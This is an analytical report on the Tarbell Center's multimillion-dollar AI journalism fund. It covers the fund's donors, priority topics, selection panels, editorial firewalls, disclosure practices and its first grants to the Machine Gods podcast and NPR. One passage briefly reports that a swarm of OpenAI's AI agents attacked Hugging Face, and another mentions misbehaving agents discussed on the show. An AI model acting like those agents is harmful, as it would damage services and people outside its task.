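Abu-Fadel writes that Tarbell had committed about $400,000 over the previous four years, largely through programmes for early-career journalists and individual reporting projects. The new fund is 25 times that amount, but the $400,000 can't include fellows' pay, so it understates what Tarbell had spent on journalists. Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025, and paying each of them $35,000, the lowest pay in the previous year's round, would have cost $560,000 in that year alone.

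The figure fits the reporting grants better. Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025. Elsewhere in its appeal on Manifund, it put the programme at $400,000 a year and hoped to double it in 2026. The reported total may therefore be one year's budget mistaken for four years of giving.

The $400,000 may also be what Tarbell has paid out in reporting grants. Dossier, citing Tarbell's public accounts, puts the average at a little over $7,600 per article. At that rate, $400,000 would cover about 50 articles, a believable number for a programme that had funded more than 25 projects by September 2025.

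In that case, Tarbell has given money away much more slowly than it planned and must find recipients for more than $9 million in little over a year. Bigger grants require fewer decisions, but a funder with a public target and a deadline may favor large outlets that can easily spend half a million dollars over small ones that need more checking and more help.

### Who is paying for the fund

Manifund's grant database lists five grants from Coefficient Giving to Tarbell, worth $23.1 million in total. The three known grants up to the end of 2025 account for about $4.7 million, which leaves about $18.4 million for the other two. Coefficient Giving seems to have made those two by mid-June 2026, because the database lists no grants from it after that. Tarbell therefore probably had the money months before it announced the fund.

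Tallinn added $807,000 in September 2026. Including his gift, the newer money totals $19.2 million, almost three quarters of all the funding the database has recorded for Tarbell since 2022. A year earlier, Tarbell was asking donors for $6.4 million to expand in 2026.

Tallinn gave his money for general support, so Tarbell may spend it on the fund or on anything else. It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving earmarked its two large grants for the fund, and neither Roush nor Abu-Fadel connects the fund to a particular gift. Donors in the database other than Coefficient Giving have given Tarbell about $2.9 million since 2022. Even if Tarbell had saved all of that for the fund, it would still need about $7.1 million from Coefficient Giving or from donors not yet in the database. Tarbell has spent much of the older money on fellows and staff, so the amount it needs from those sources is probably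 higher.

The calculation could be off because the database leaves out some smaller donors and Tarbell has until the end of 2027 to raise more. Neither is likely to change the result much unless a second very large donor contributes.

An earmark would still matter, because a donor can attach subjects to it. The Future of Life Institute gave its $150,000 for Tarbell's reporting grants and listed possible topics, including frontier models, the inner workings of leading AI companies, and lobbying over AI policy. Tarbell listed nearly the same topics in its first call to reporters. The institute may have copied Tarbell's own programme description, which would be ordinary. Either way, the institute could see before it gave which subjects its money would support.

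### What the fund wants covered

Tarbell has named eight priority areas for the fund. Most overlap with the list it published for reporting grants in June 2026, which Roush also reported. The areas also closely match the concerns Tarbell described to AI safety donors in its 2025 appeal.

| Priority area | On the June list? | Related concern in the 2025 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability reporting on frontier AI companies | Yes | Companies may break voluntary safety promises |
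| Lobbying and campaign finance | As part of policy and politics | Industry may shape regulation out of public view |
| AI policy in the US, UK and EU | As part of policy and politics | Editors have no time to develop expertise in AI governance |
| Incidents involving AI | No | Reporters may miss early signs of larger dangers |
| Explainers and analysis | Yes | Decision-makers lack accurate information |
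| AI's transformative potential | No | Journalists doubt that transformative AI is near |
| Developments in China | Yes | Understaffed newsrooms neglect Chinese policy |
| Effects on labour markets | Yes | AI may cause mass unemployment |

The overlap with the appeal shows that Tarbell's view of AI helped determine the list, but not that a donor dictated any of it. Tarbell wrote both documents and would naturally fund the gaps it had complained about. Most of the subjects would also appear on an ordinary editor's list. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still want to know who pays for AI lobbying or whether people are losing jobs to AI.

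Incident reporting, one of the two additions since June, means investigating cases in which AI caused harm or behaved dangerously. This can be useful, as in aviation, where crash investigators have made flying much safer. But a reporter assigned to incidents will write mostly about failures, so a newsroom that adds one without also adding a reporter to cover AI's successes will publish a more negative mix of stories.

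"AI's transformative potential" is a broad phrase. An accelerationist could propose a series on AI and new medicines under that heading, and Tarbell might well accept it. The phrase could also refer to the belief that AI will soon remake society, which underlies much of the AI safety movement's worry. A reporter who thinks AI will turn out to be a fairly ordinary technology would have to apply under a heading whose premise they dispute. The first few grants in this area will show more clearly than the wording how Tarbell interprets the phrase.

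Lobbying is a similar case. Roush lists the priority as "investigations into lobbying and campaign financing", which would cover groups that lobby for strict AI laws and groups that lobby against them. Abu-Fadel describes it more narrowly, as reporting on how frontier AI companies and aligned political groups influence American politics and regulation. Under the narrower reading, a newsroom could get money to investigate a pro-AI super-PAC more easily than to investigate organisations supported by Coefficient Giving. Tarbell could settle the matter by saying it welcomes both kinds of proposal.

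Roush's list also omits governments and armies, which were on the June list. It doesn't mention the environment either, though earlier in 2026 Tarbell suggested AI's environmental footprint as a possible story for its reporting grants. Newsrooms may be able to fit these subjects under policy or accountability, and a list of priorities doesn't necessarily rule out other subjects. But an editor choosing between two proposals will probably send the one that matches a listed priority.

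The list of eight subjects would matter most at a regional newspaper with no AI reporter, where it would largely determine what the new coverage was about. A national newspaper with ten AI reporters might have covered all eight anyway.

### Who chooses the newsrooms

Tarbell promises in its Idealist profile to choose recipients on merit, regardless of ideology, but says in the same sentence that some programmes have priority areas and that it selects on merit *within* them. The promise of neutrality therefore applies to the applicants, after Tarbell has chosen the subjects.

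In early 2026 a panel of journalists assessed proposals for Tarbell's reporting grants, according to Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*. They considered whether a story would help the public understand AI's risks, opportunities and effects on society, how many people it would reach, whether the applicant had done similar work before, and whether the plan and budget were realistic. Proposals did better if an established outlet with a large audience was likely to publish the story.

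At least three of the five panellists had other ties to Tarbell. Hashim edits *Transformer*, which Tarbell publishes. Timothy B. Lee edits *Understanding AI*, which has hosted a Tarbell fellow. Casey Newton had worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, *Platformer*, and now co-hosts *Machine Gods*, which received the larger of the fund's first two grants. The other two panellists were an editor at the Wall Street Journal and a former editor at Axios. Few journalists know AI well, so Tarbell would struggle to find five qualified people with no connection to it. But with ties like these, the fund needs a rule about when a panellist must step aside.

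Dossier, citing Tarbell's website, adds that staff make the final decision when the judges disagree, and presents this as the real editorial power. That fairly describes any funder's power, but it proves less than Dossier suggests, because the staff's decision affects only proposals on which experienced journalists disagreed. Showing bias would require knowing which of those proposals the staff rejected.

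Roush's report on the new fund doesn't mention a selection panel or criteria. Judging an institution is also harder than judging a story. A panel can judge a pitch about one company by reading it, but the value of a three-person team depends on its editor, the outlet's habits and stories nobody has thought of yet. Judges have to rely more on reputation and trust, and they may find it easier to trust people who share their views on AI.

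If Tarbell weighs audience size as heavily for this fund as for its reporting grants, national outlets will start with an advantage. The fund would then probably reach more readers per dollar, but much of its money would go to newsrooms that can already afford some AI coverage, where it would make less difference.

### The two firewalls

The firewall between donors and Tarbell should prevent Coefficient Giving from influencing whether a particular newspaper gets a grant, and the firewall between Tarbell and newsrooms should prevent Tarbell from influencing what the newspaper then publishes.

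The first of these can do little when staff already agree with a donor. Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, used to direct the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics who study existential risks. According to the 2025 appeal, he also sat on the boards of FAR AI, an AI safety research group, and SecureBio, which works to prevent engineered pandemics. A donor who worries about AI catastrophe would not need to tell him what to do. But Tarbell's partnerships director, Leah Harrison, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg as a reporter, editor and newsroom trainer, and is likely to know when a newsroom would resent interference.

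AI safety donors also seem to see Tarbell as part of their field. Manifund's database lists it under AI governance, policy and advocacy, and under building the AI safety field. Donations that individuals made through Manifund are labeled "Advocacy". These labels are Manifund's, and it may have had no better category for a journalism charity, but they are still relevant to a newsroom that wants to know what Tarbell's donors hope to achieve.

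Tarbell returned its Manifund donations over the hiring of Caroline Ellison and said it would no longer accept funds through the platform. That decision showed some principle, or at least some concern for its reputation. But the donations came to about 0.1% of its recorded income, so returning them doesn't show that Tarbell would turn down money from Coefficient Giving.

The firewall between Tarbell and the newsrooms should work better for institutional grants than for reporting grants. Applicants for reporting grants propose a particular story, so Tarbell knows a good deal about the article before it pays for it. A newsroom that applies for funding for a team can describe a subject and leave the choice of stories to its editors. If the team then finds that critics have treated an AI company unfairly, the announced terms don't prevent the newsroom from publishing that and keeping the grant.

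How well the firewall limits donor influence will depend heavily on the wording of the grant agreements. WNET's agreement for its pension series described the problem in the donor's terms. A Tarbell agreement could avoid this by stating only the subject and the amount. If Tarbell instead used the agreement to ask the newsroom to "raise awareness of AI risks", the donor's conclusion would be part of the assignment before the firewall took effect.

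Neither firewall covers grant renewal. A large newspaper that lost a $300,000 grant could move the reporters to another desk, but a start-up that got most of its first year's budget from Tarbell might have to close. Its founders would know this whenever they planned a story that could annoy the people at Tarbell. The fund accepts both, and the same written rules protect the newspaper much better. Tarbell could reduce the pressure by announcing early which grants it will not renew, or by paying for several years at the start.

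### What readers will be told

Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000, Abu-Fadel reports. It said on an early fundraising page that it would not take anonymous gifts above that amount. This is a strong rule for an organisation of Tarbell's size, since an anonymous donor would have to make ten separate $10,000 gifts to supply 1% of the fund. The Institute for Nonprofit News sets its threshold at $5,000, but the difference hardly matters when one donor has given Tarbell $23.1 million.

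Readers could judge who has the most influence better from the percentage of Tarbell's income that comes from its largest donor than from a list of names. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists 11 funders for Tarbell without amounts, so a reader might conclude that Tarbell has a broad base of support and that Coefficient Giving is one donor among many. Tarbell's own site has shown amounts in ranges, which helps, but a range as wide as $100,000 to $1 million still leaves a donor's share unclear.

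Disclosure by newsrooms is a weaker safeguard. According to Abu-Fadel, Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Dossier reports Tarbell as saying that every article funded by a reporting grant carries a disclosure line. The two accounts may concern different programmes, with a request for newsrooms that host fellows and a firmer rule for individual stories. Neither account establishes what a newsroom with an institutional grant must do.

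Tarbell could make disclosure of its funding a condition of every grant. If it only requested disclosure, the decision would stay with editors, who sometimes forget, as NBC did in 2025. A line naming the funder doesn't change the reporting, so requiring one would harm independence less than other conditions would, though some might still object that a funder with a firewall shouldn't tell a newsroom what to print.

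Newsrooms would also need to know which articles should carry the disclosure notice. With a reporting grant, it goes under one article. But a funded team may publish a hundred articles in a year, some by reporters whose pay Tarbell covers only in part. The outlet's other desks may also write about Tarbell's donors. A politics reporter covering a bill that Coefficient Giving's grantees support, for example, may not know that the newsroom has a Tarbell grant. It would be sensible to put the notice on everything the funded team publishes and on any other article that deals with Tarbell or its main donors.

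### Donors who invested in Anthropic

The two people behind most of Tarbell's money have both invested in Anthropic, a company that Tarbell's grantees will cover. Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and said that Tallinn had led it and Moskovitz had taken part.

It is harder to establish how much Anthropic stock either man still holds, and in whose name. Dossier calls Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic but gives no figure or source. If he holds shares himself, he profits when Anthropic's value rises. If a foundation holds them, the gains go to charity, but they may pay for more AI journalism, in which case the reporters' funding would still depend partly on Anthropic's success.

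Dossier argues that Anthropic wants heavy regulation to keep out competitors, and that frightening articles about AI help bring it about. This is possible, but strict rules for frontier AI companies would also bind Anthropic, and could slow its products or raise its costs. A critical story about OpenAI could benefit Anthropic more simply, by helping it win customers whether or not a new law follows.

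The stake also gives the donors a financial reason to dislike critical reporting on Anthropic. The evidence so far suggests that this has not protected the company. Tani found in 2025 that Tarbell's fellows had criticised Anthropic, and Tarbell's call for reporting grants named it among the companies that journalists might investigate, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. But those fellows worked at outlets that mostly did not depend on Tarbell. A start-up with a large Tarbell grant would have more reason to avoid criticising Anthropic.

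None of the safeguards Crosson described deals with donors' investments. The firewalls should stop an investor from asking for a gentler story, but they don't make the investor's existence known to readers. To learn about Moskovitz's connection, a reader of a Tarbell-funded article on Anthropic would have to notice Tarbell's name, look up its donors, discover whose foundation works with Coefficient Giving, and then find out what he had invested in. Tallinn is even harder to spot because the Field Guide lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs his money, but doesn't list him.

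*Transformer* is much stricter with its own staff, whom it bars from owning even funds devoted to AI. It has good reason to be, since staff reporters, unlike donors, write the articles. But its disclosure rule would not require a note about donors in an article about Anthropic that mentions none of them, even though the reporter could not have owned any Anthropic shares.

Tarbell could close this gap without turning away any donors. It could ask anyone who gives more than, say, $100,000 to disclose any investments in frontier AI companies, publish the answers beside the donor list, and send them to the newsrooms it funds. An editor could then mention a donor's stake in Anthropic in a story about the company. Some donors might object to revealing private holdings, but they would be funding journalists to examine companies they partly own.

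### Crosson's case for the fund

Crosson told Semafor that newsrooms need resources of their own to cover AI well, and that institutional grants would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. The second claim has some merit, because under the fund an editor can hire anyone, including a reporter who has never taken Tarbell's course and thinks its donors are wrong about AI. This answers part of Tani's 2025 objection to the fellowship.

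The fund can also support kinds of journalism that the fellowship could not. Tani describes it as covering both mainstream and independent media, and a young reporter on a nine-month placement could hardly have started a twice-weekly show. But ten outlets making podcasts, newsletters and investigations could still all share the same idea of what is important about AI.

How Tarbell divides the money will partly determine whether the perspectives become more varied. With twenty-five grants, it could fund a conservative magazine, a trade publication for engineers, a local newspaper near a data centre and an outlet that is enthusiastic about AI. If it spends $6 million on two large projects, it will have enough left for about nine average grants and will be more tempted to choose safe and familiar applicants.

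It also depends on who applies. Editors who regard Tarbell as an arm of the AI safety movement may not want its name on their work, even with complete control over what they publish. Tarbell would then be choosing from a pool of applicants that already leaned towards its own views. It could counter this by approaching sceptical outlets and offering them money on the same terms.

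## October to December 2026: the first two grants and the response

Tarbell announced its first two grants along with the fund, so it must have chosen both recipients before other newsrooms could apply. New funds often begin this way, since a well-known recipient gives later applicants an idea of what the funder likes. The larger grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a show about AI that had not yet started. The other, $250,000, went to NPR's existing Power and Influence team.

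### From *Hard Fork* to *Machine Gods*

Casey Newton and Kevin Roose hosted *Hard Fork*, a weekly technology podcast, at the New York Times. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that when they pitched the show in 2021, they expected to talk mostly about cryptocurrency. It began in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI soon became its main subject. The hosts regularly interviewed executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked them from the start how they planned to build their systems safely. In February 2023 Roose published a long conversation with a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that Newton calls unhinged. Newton credits the conversation with bringing discussion of AI safety into the mainstream.

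NPR (2026) announced on September 16 that the pair would make a new video-first show with the network. The show, *Machine Gods*, started in the week of October 19. It is free and comes out on Wednesdays and Fridays, and public radio stations will carry it from early 2027.

Newton and Roose were already taking warnings about AI seriously when the Times was paying for their show, so if they do the same on *Machine Gods*, the grant is probably not the reason. But Tarbell could pick hosts whose outlook it knew and help them publish twice as often, so that listeners would hear more from them without either host having changed his mind.

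The move also allows a comparison that research on donors has mostly lacked, because the hosts and the subject would be the same but the source of funding would differ. Researchers could compare the last year of *Hard Fork* with the first year of *Machine Gods*, recording who the guests were, how long the hosts spent on dangers and on benefits, and how hard they pressed each company.

They would have to allow for changes in the news. In the months before the launch, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and employees left AI labs warning of catastrophe, so any show about AI would probably have become gloomier. Following a few other AI podcasts over the same two years would show roughly how much. It would be harder to separate the effect of Tarbell's money from the effects of working with NPR and running their own company.

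### The company behind the show

The hosts of *Machine Gods* have their own company, Machine Gods Media, although Tani calls the show "NPR's new video podcast". In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) write that they formed an LLC, leased an office and raised the money for the show. Roush lists the show and the NPR team as separate grantees and doesn't name the legal recipient of the $480,000. The recipient is most likely the hosts' company.

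The difference matters because a company's owners can profit from selling it. When a donor helps a nonprofit newsroom build an audience, the audience stays with the charity. If Newton and Roose sold Machine Gods Media, as the hosts of TBPN sold their talk show to OpenAI, they could profit from something a charitable grant had helped to build. They have announced no plan to sell. Owning the company also gives them some protection, because neither NPR nor Tarbell can dismiss them from it.

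Tarbell is one of the podcast's three named funders. The others are the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's philanthropic and investment company, according to Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The hosts also plan to earn money from advertising, live events and merchandise. They have not said how much the other two funders gave, so it is unclear how heavily the show depends on Tarbell.

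The $480,000 grant is substantial for a podcast. The show releases two episodes a week, so if the hosts spend the money in one year, it will cover about $4,600 per episode. The same amount would pay the four named producers $120,000 each for a year, though the show also has other staff. Losing the grant would hurt, but the two hosts bring an audience with them, so advertisers could plausibly replace the money. The small start-ups that might apply to the fund later will seldom have that option.

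### "AI realism"

Newton and Roose call their approach "AI realism". They describe a public debate that swings between sceptics and accelerationists. Sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, think large language models have flaws that will keep them from becoming anything like superintelligent. The hosts suspect both groups of some self-interest, since an academic may have spent a career on rival ways of building AI, and an investor may own companies that regulation would slow down. Newton and Roose write that hundreds of millions of people are between the two groups and just want to know what the week's news means for them.

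The AI safety movement is neither of these extremes. Newton and Roose separately discuss people who warn of catastrophe, and say they "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". The hosts do not suggest that these people might have interests of their own, though some have built careers on AI safety. A sceptic could reasonably object that this middle position assumes AI is on its way to becoming extremely powerful, which is the main point in dispute. Tarbell and its donors make the same assumption.

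However, the hosts are much more cheerful than Tarbell was in its 2025 appeal to donors. They say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists", because journalism that offers only panic leaves people feeling hopeless. They like trying new tools and were amazed to see software solve decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon. They think journalists are being timid if they never ask "what could go right?" They don't think dystopia is certain, but they don't expect the utopia that some of AI's promoters have promised either.

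The show's good-humoured hosts would be an odd choice if Tarbell simply wanted to frighten the public. It may have chosen them because they are popular and know the subject, which are ordinary reasons to fund a show. A donor who worries about AI could also prefer good-humoured hosts because listeners trust them more when they do sound worried. It is impossible to tell from the show's tone which of these reasons mattered.

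In the first episode, the hosts discussed misbehaving AI agents, the government's response to them, and a "sloppelganger" that was taking sales from Roose's book on Amazon. In the second, they invited two safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI to give their side. Agents and the firings were both in the news, so an editor with no AI safety funding could have picked the same subjects. The fired researchers are a more delicate choice for a show with Tarbell's money, given the earlier dispute with OpenAI over NBC's story. A fair programme would ask OpenAI to respond to their account and would cover people who leave Anthropic on bad terms just as readily. Two episodes are too few to judge whether the show does either.

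### NPR's Power and Influence team

The $250,000 will help NPR's Power and Influence team expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power, Tani reported. It would pay two reporters $120,000 each for a year and leave $10,000 for other costs.

The team covers more than AI, so the grant will affect what it writes about even if it affects nothing else. The grant does not pay for reporting on the influence of oil or drug companies, for example. The team's other investigations may shrink unless NPR uses the money to hire someone new. NPR could show that it had done so by publishing the number of reporters on the team before and after the grant.

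This grant also raises a problem that *Machine Gods* mostly avoids, because anyone who investigates money in AI politics will eventually come across organisations supported by Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's main donor. Obvious subjects for the team include the pro-AI super-PAC Leading the Future, the donors and groups on the other side, and any political spending by Anthropic or its investors. Investigating only the super-PAC would be useful, but it would give listeners a lopsided account of who is trying to influence AI policy.

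The PBS "perception test" that stopped the pension series in 2014 does not bind NPR, which is a separate organisation, but it is still a useful comparison. John Arnold gave money directly to a programme about pensions while he campaigned to cut them. Coefficient Giving gives to Tarbell, which gives to NPR, and NPR's team has a broader subject than one proposed reform. Many listeners would accept that as enough distance. Others would notice that money from one side of a political dispute was helping to pay for an investigation of it, and would suspect influence whether or not there was any. The grant would more easily meet the Institute for Nonprofit News standard, which has no perception test.

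### NPR after the federal cuts

NPR received the grant at a difficult time for public broadcasting. In the summer of 2025, Congress ended federal funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had passed it on to public television and radio. According to Media Nation, a blog about the news business, local stations, especially in rural and poorer areas, depended on that money more than the national networks did. NPR and PBS cut their budgets to help the stations survive.

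NPR in turn depends on those stations, which pay to broadcast its programmes. The Knight, MacArthur and Ford foundations and others put together $26.5 million in emergency support for stations and hoped to reach $50 million by the end of 2025. Tarbell's $250,000 grant to NPR is about 1% of the smaller sum. It was too small to rescue the network, and losing it would not threaten NPR. But managers who are cutting budgets find it harder to refuse money, and the few reporters paid from the grant could still lose their jobs when it ends.

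Media Nation also warned that the rescue could harm local news outlets, because those outlets seek money from many of the same foundations. Tarbell's money is less likely to do so, because it comes mainly from donors who fund AI safety and might otherwise have paid for research or lobbying. It therefore probably adds to journalism's total funding. But NPR can't use it to keep a rural station on the air.

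### What audiences learn about the funding

Newton and Roose disclosed their funders promptly. Semafor reported the Tarbell grant on October 4, about two weeks before the first episode. During launch week, the hosts named all three funders in *Platformer*, Newton's newsletter, and wrote that the funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions", according to Newsroom America. NBC, by contrast, added its note about Tarbell only after publishing its story and hearing from OpenAI.

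A list of funders is much less informative when the audience doesn't know where those funders got their money. Few listeners will have heard of Tarbell, and its full name, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, sounds like a journalism school. Someone who sees it listed next to Hewlett and Emerson Collective learns that a charity helped pay for the show, but nothing about Tarbell's own donors.

NPR's publicity reaches people who may never read *Platformer*. Newsroom America's *NPR launching new AI podcast 'Machine Gods'* (2026), a summary of a promotional email that NPR sent in late October, covers the hosts, their approach and NPR's paid subscription, but no funders. This is weak evidence of a lapse, because the summary may have left out a funding statement and few people expect one in an advertisement. The radio broadcasts will matter more, because people listening in the car can't see a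 web page and will know about Tarbell only if someone mentions it on air.

Newton already uses a better form of disclosure for a different conflict. His fiancé works at Anthropic, and he said so at the top of his September column, with a link to a longer statement. The column was mostly a farewell to *Hard Fork*, but he explained that he included the note because the column "mentions AI". This is stricter than *Transformer*'s policy on funders because Newton treats the whole subject of AI as a conflict, so readers learn about his connection even when he writes about one of Anthropic's rivals.

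The hosts could do the same for Tarbell with one sentence per episode, saying that it helps fund the show and gets most of its money from a donor that supports work on AI safety. The Power and Influence team could put a similar line under its articles on AI. Some listeners would stop noticing a sentence they heard twice a week, but the disclosure would already be in place when a story made it relevant.

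### Newton's earlier ties to Tarbell

Newton had dealt with Tarbell before the grant, as a panellist for its reporting grants and through *Platformer*. According to Abu-Fadel, Roose told Semafor that Tarbell did not interfere with editorial decisions in that earlier work.

Roose's statement is specific, and no one has contradicted it. But he was describing Newton's newsletter, not his own work, and he now co-owns a company that Tarbell supports. Newton would be a better source, and a former *Platformer* editor or reporter with no stake in *Machine Gods* would be better still.

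Even if Roose is right about interference, Newton's earlier relationship with Tarbell raises a question about selection. Tarbell already knew and trusted Newton, and his new company received one of the fund's first two grants before any open round. The project may well have been the best available, but an applicant whom nobody at Tarbell had met could still wonder whether an equally good proposal would have had the same chance. Tarbell could answer this by explaining how it chose the first two grantees and whether it considered any others.

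Newton's connection to Anthropic comes from his private life and has nothing to do with Tarbell. It is more direct than the connection through the grant because it involves his own household. A listener who suspected favoritism toward Anthropic could note that one host is engaged to an Anthropic employee, that major donors to one of the show's funders invested in Anthropic, and that an early episode featured people OpenAI had fired. None of this shows bias, and Newton was open about his own connection, but it does mean that the hosts' treatment of Anthropic will get more scrutiny than their treatment of any other company. Letting Roose lead the interviews with Anthropic's executives would be a simple precaution.

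### The response

The fund prompted surprisingly little public argument. Trade publications mostly repeated what Tarbell or Semafor had said. Roush's article in Talking Biz News includes the phrase "our grantees", so that passage seems to come straight from Tarbell's announcement. Abu-Fadel went somewhat further and wrote that Coefficient Giving's support raises questions about how Tarbell separates its own interests from the journalism it pays for. She thought the biggest unknown was where the rest of the money would go.

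The harshest recent criticism appeared before the pledge. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the *Washington Examiner* on September 17, Crozier (2026) argued that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. This charge is more pointed than the *Examiner*'s 2025 claim that donors were paying for coverage of their favourite cause. If the donors are really helping a company they have invested in, readers should treat the coverage more like marketing.

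Part of that charge is well founded, since major donors to Tarbell did invest in Anthropic. But "allies" could mean shareholders, former colleagues or people who merely agree with the company about risk, and these groups have different reasons to help it. Moskovitz's foundation was also funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed. Crozier's account would be more convincing if the fund's grantees investigated OpenAI and Google but consistently left Anthropic alone.

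No frontier AI company seems to have commented publicly on the fund. OpenAI complained about Tarbell in 2025 after a particular story, and companies may again wait until a grantee publishes something they dislike. They also have reason to keep quiet, because criticizing the fund would draw attention to it and, in OpenAI's case, to the company's own gifts to newsrooms.

Any newsroom that covers AI could apply for a grant, and an editor considering it may not want to publish a critical article about the fund first. There is no evidence that this has stopped anyone from publishing one, and journalists may simply have found a grant programme dull. But as more newsrooms take Tarbell's money or hope for it, fewer will be able to report on Tarbell without a conflict of interest.

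Tarbell does not appear to have announced any further grants by early December, but this does not indicate a delay because the open round runs until December 11.
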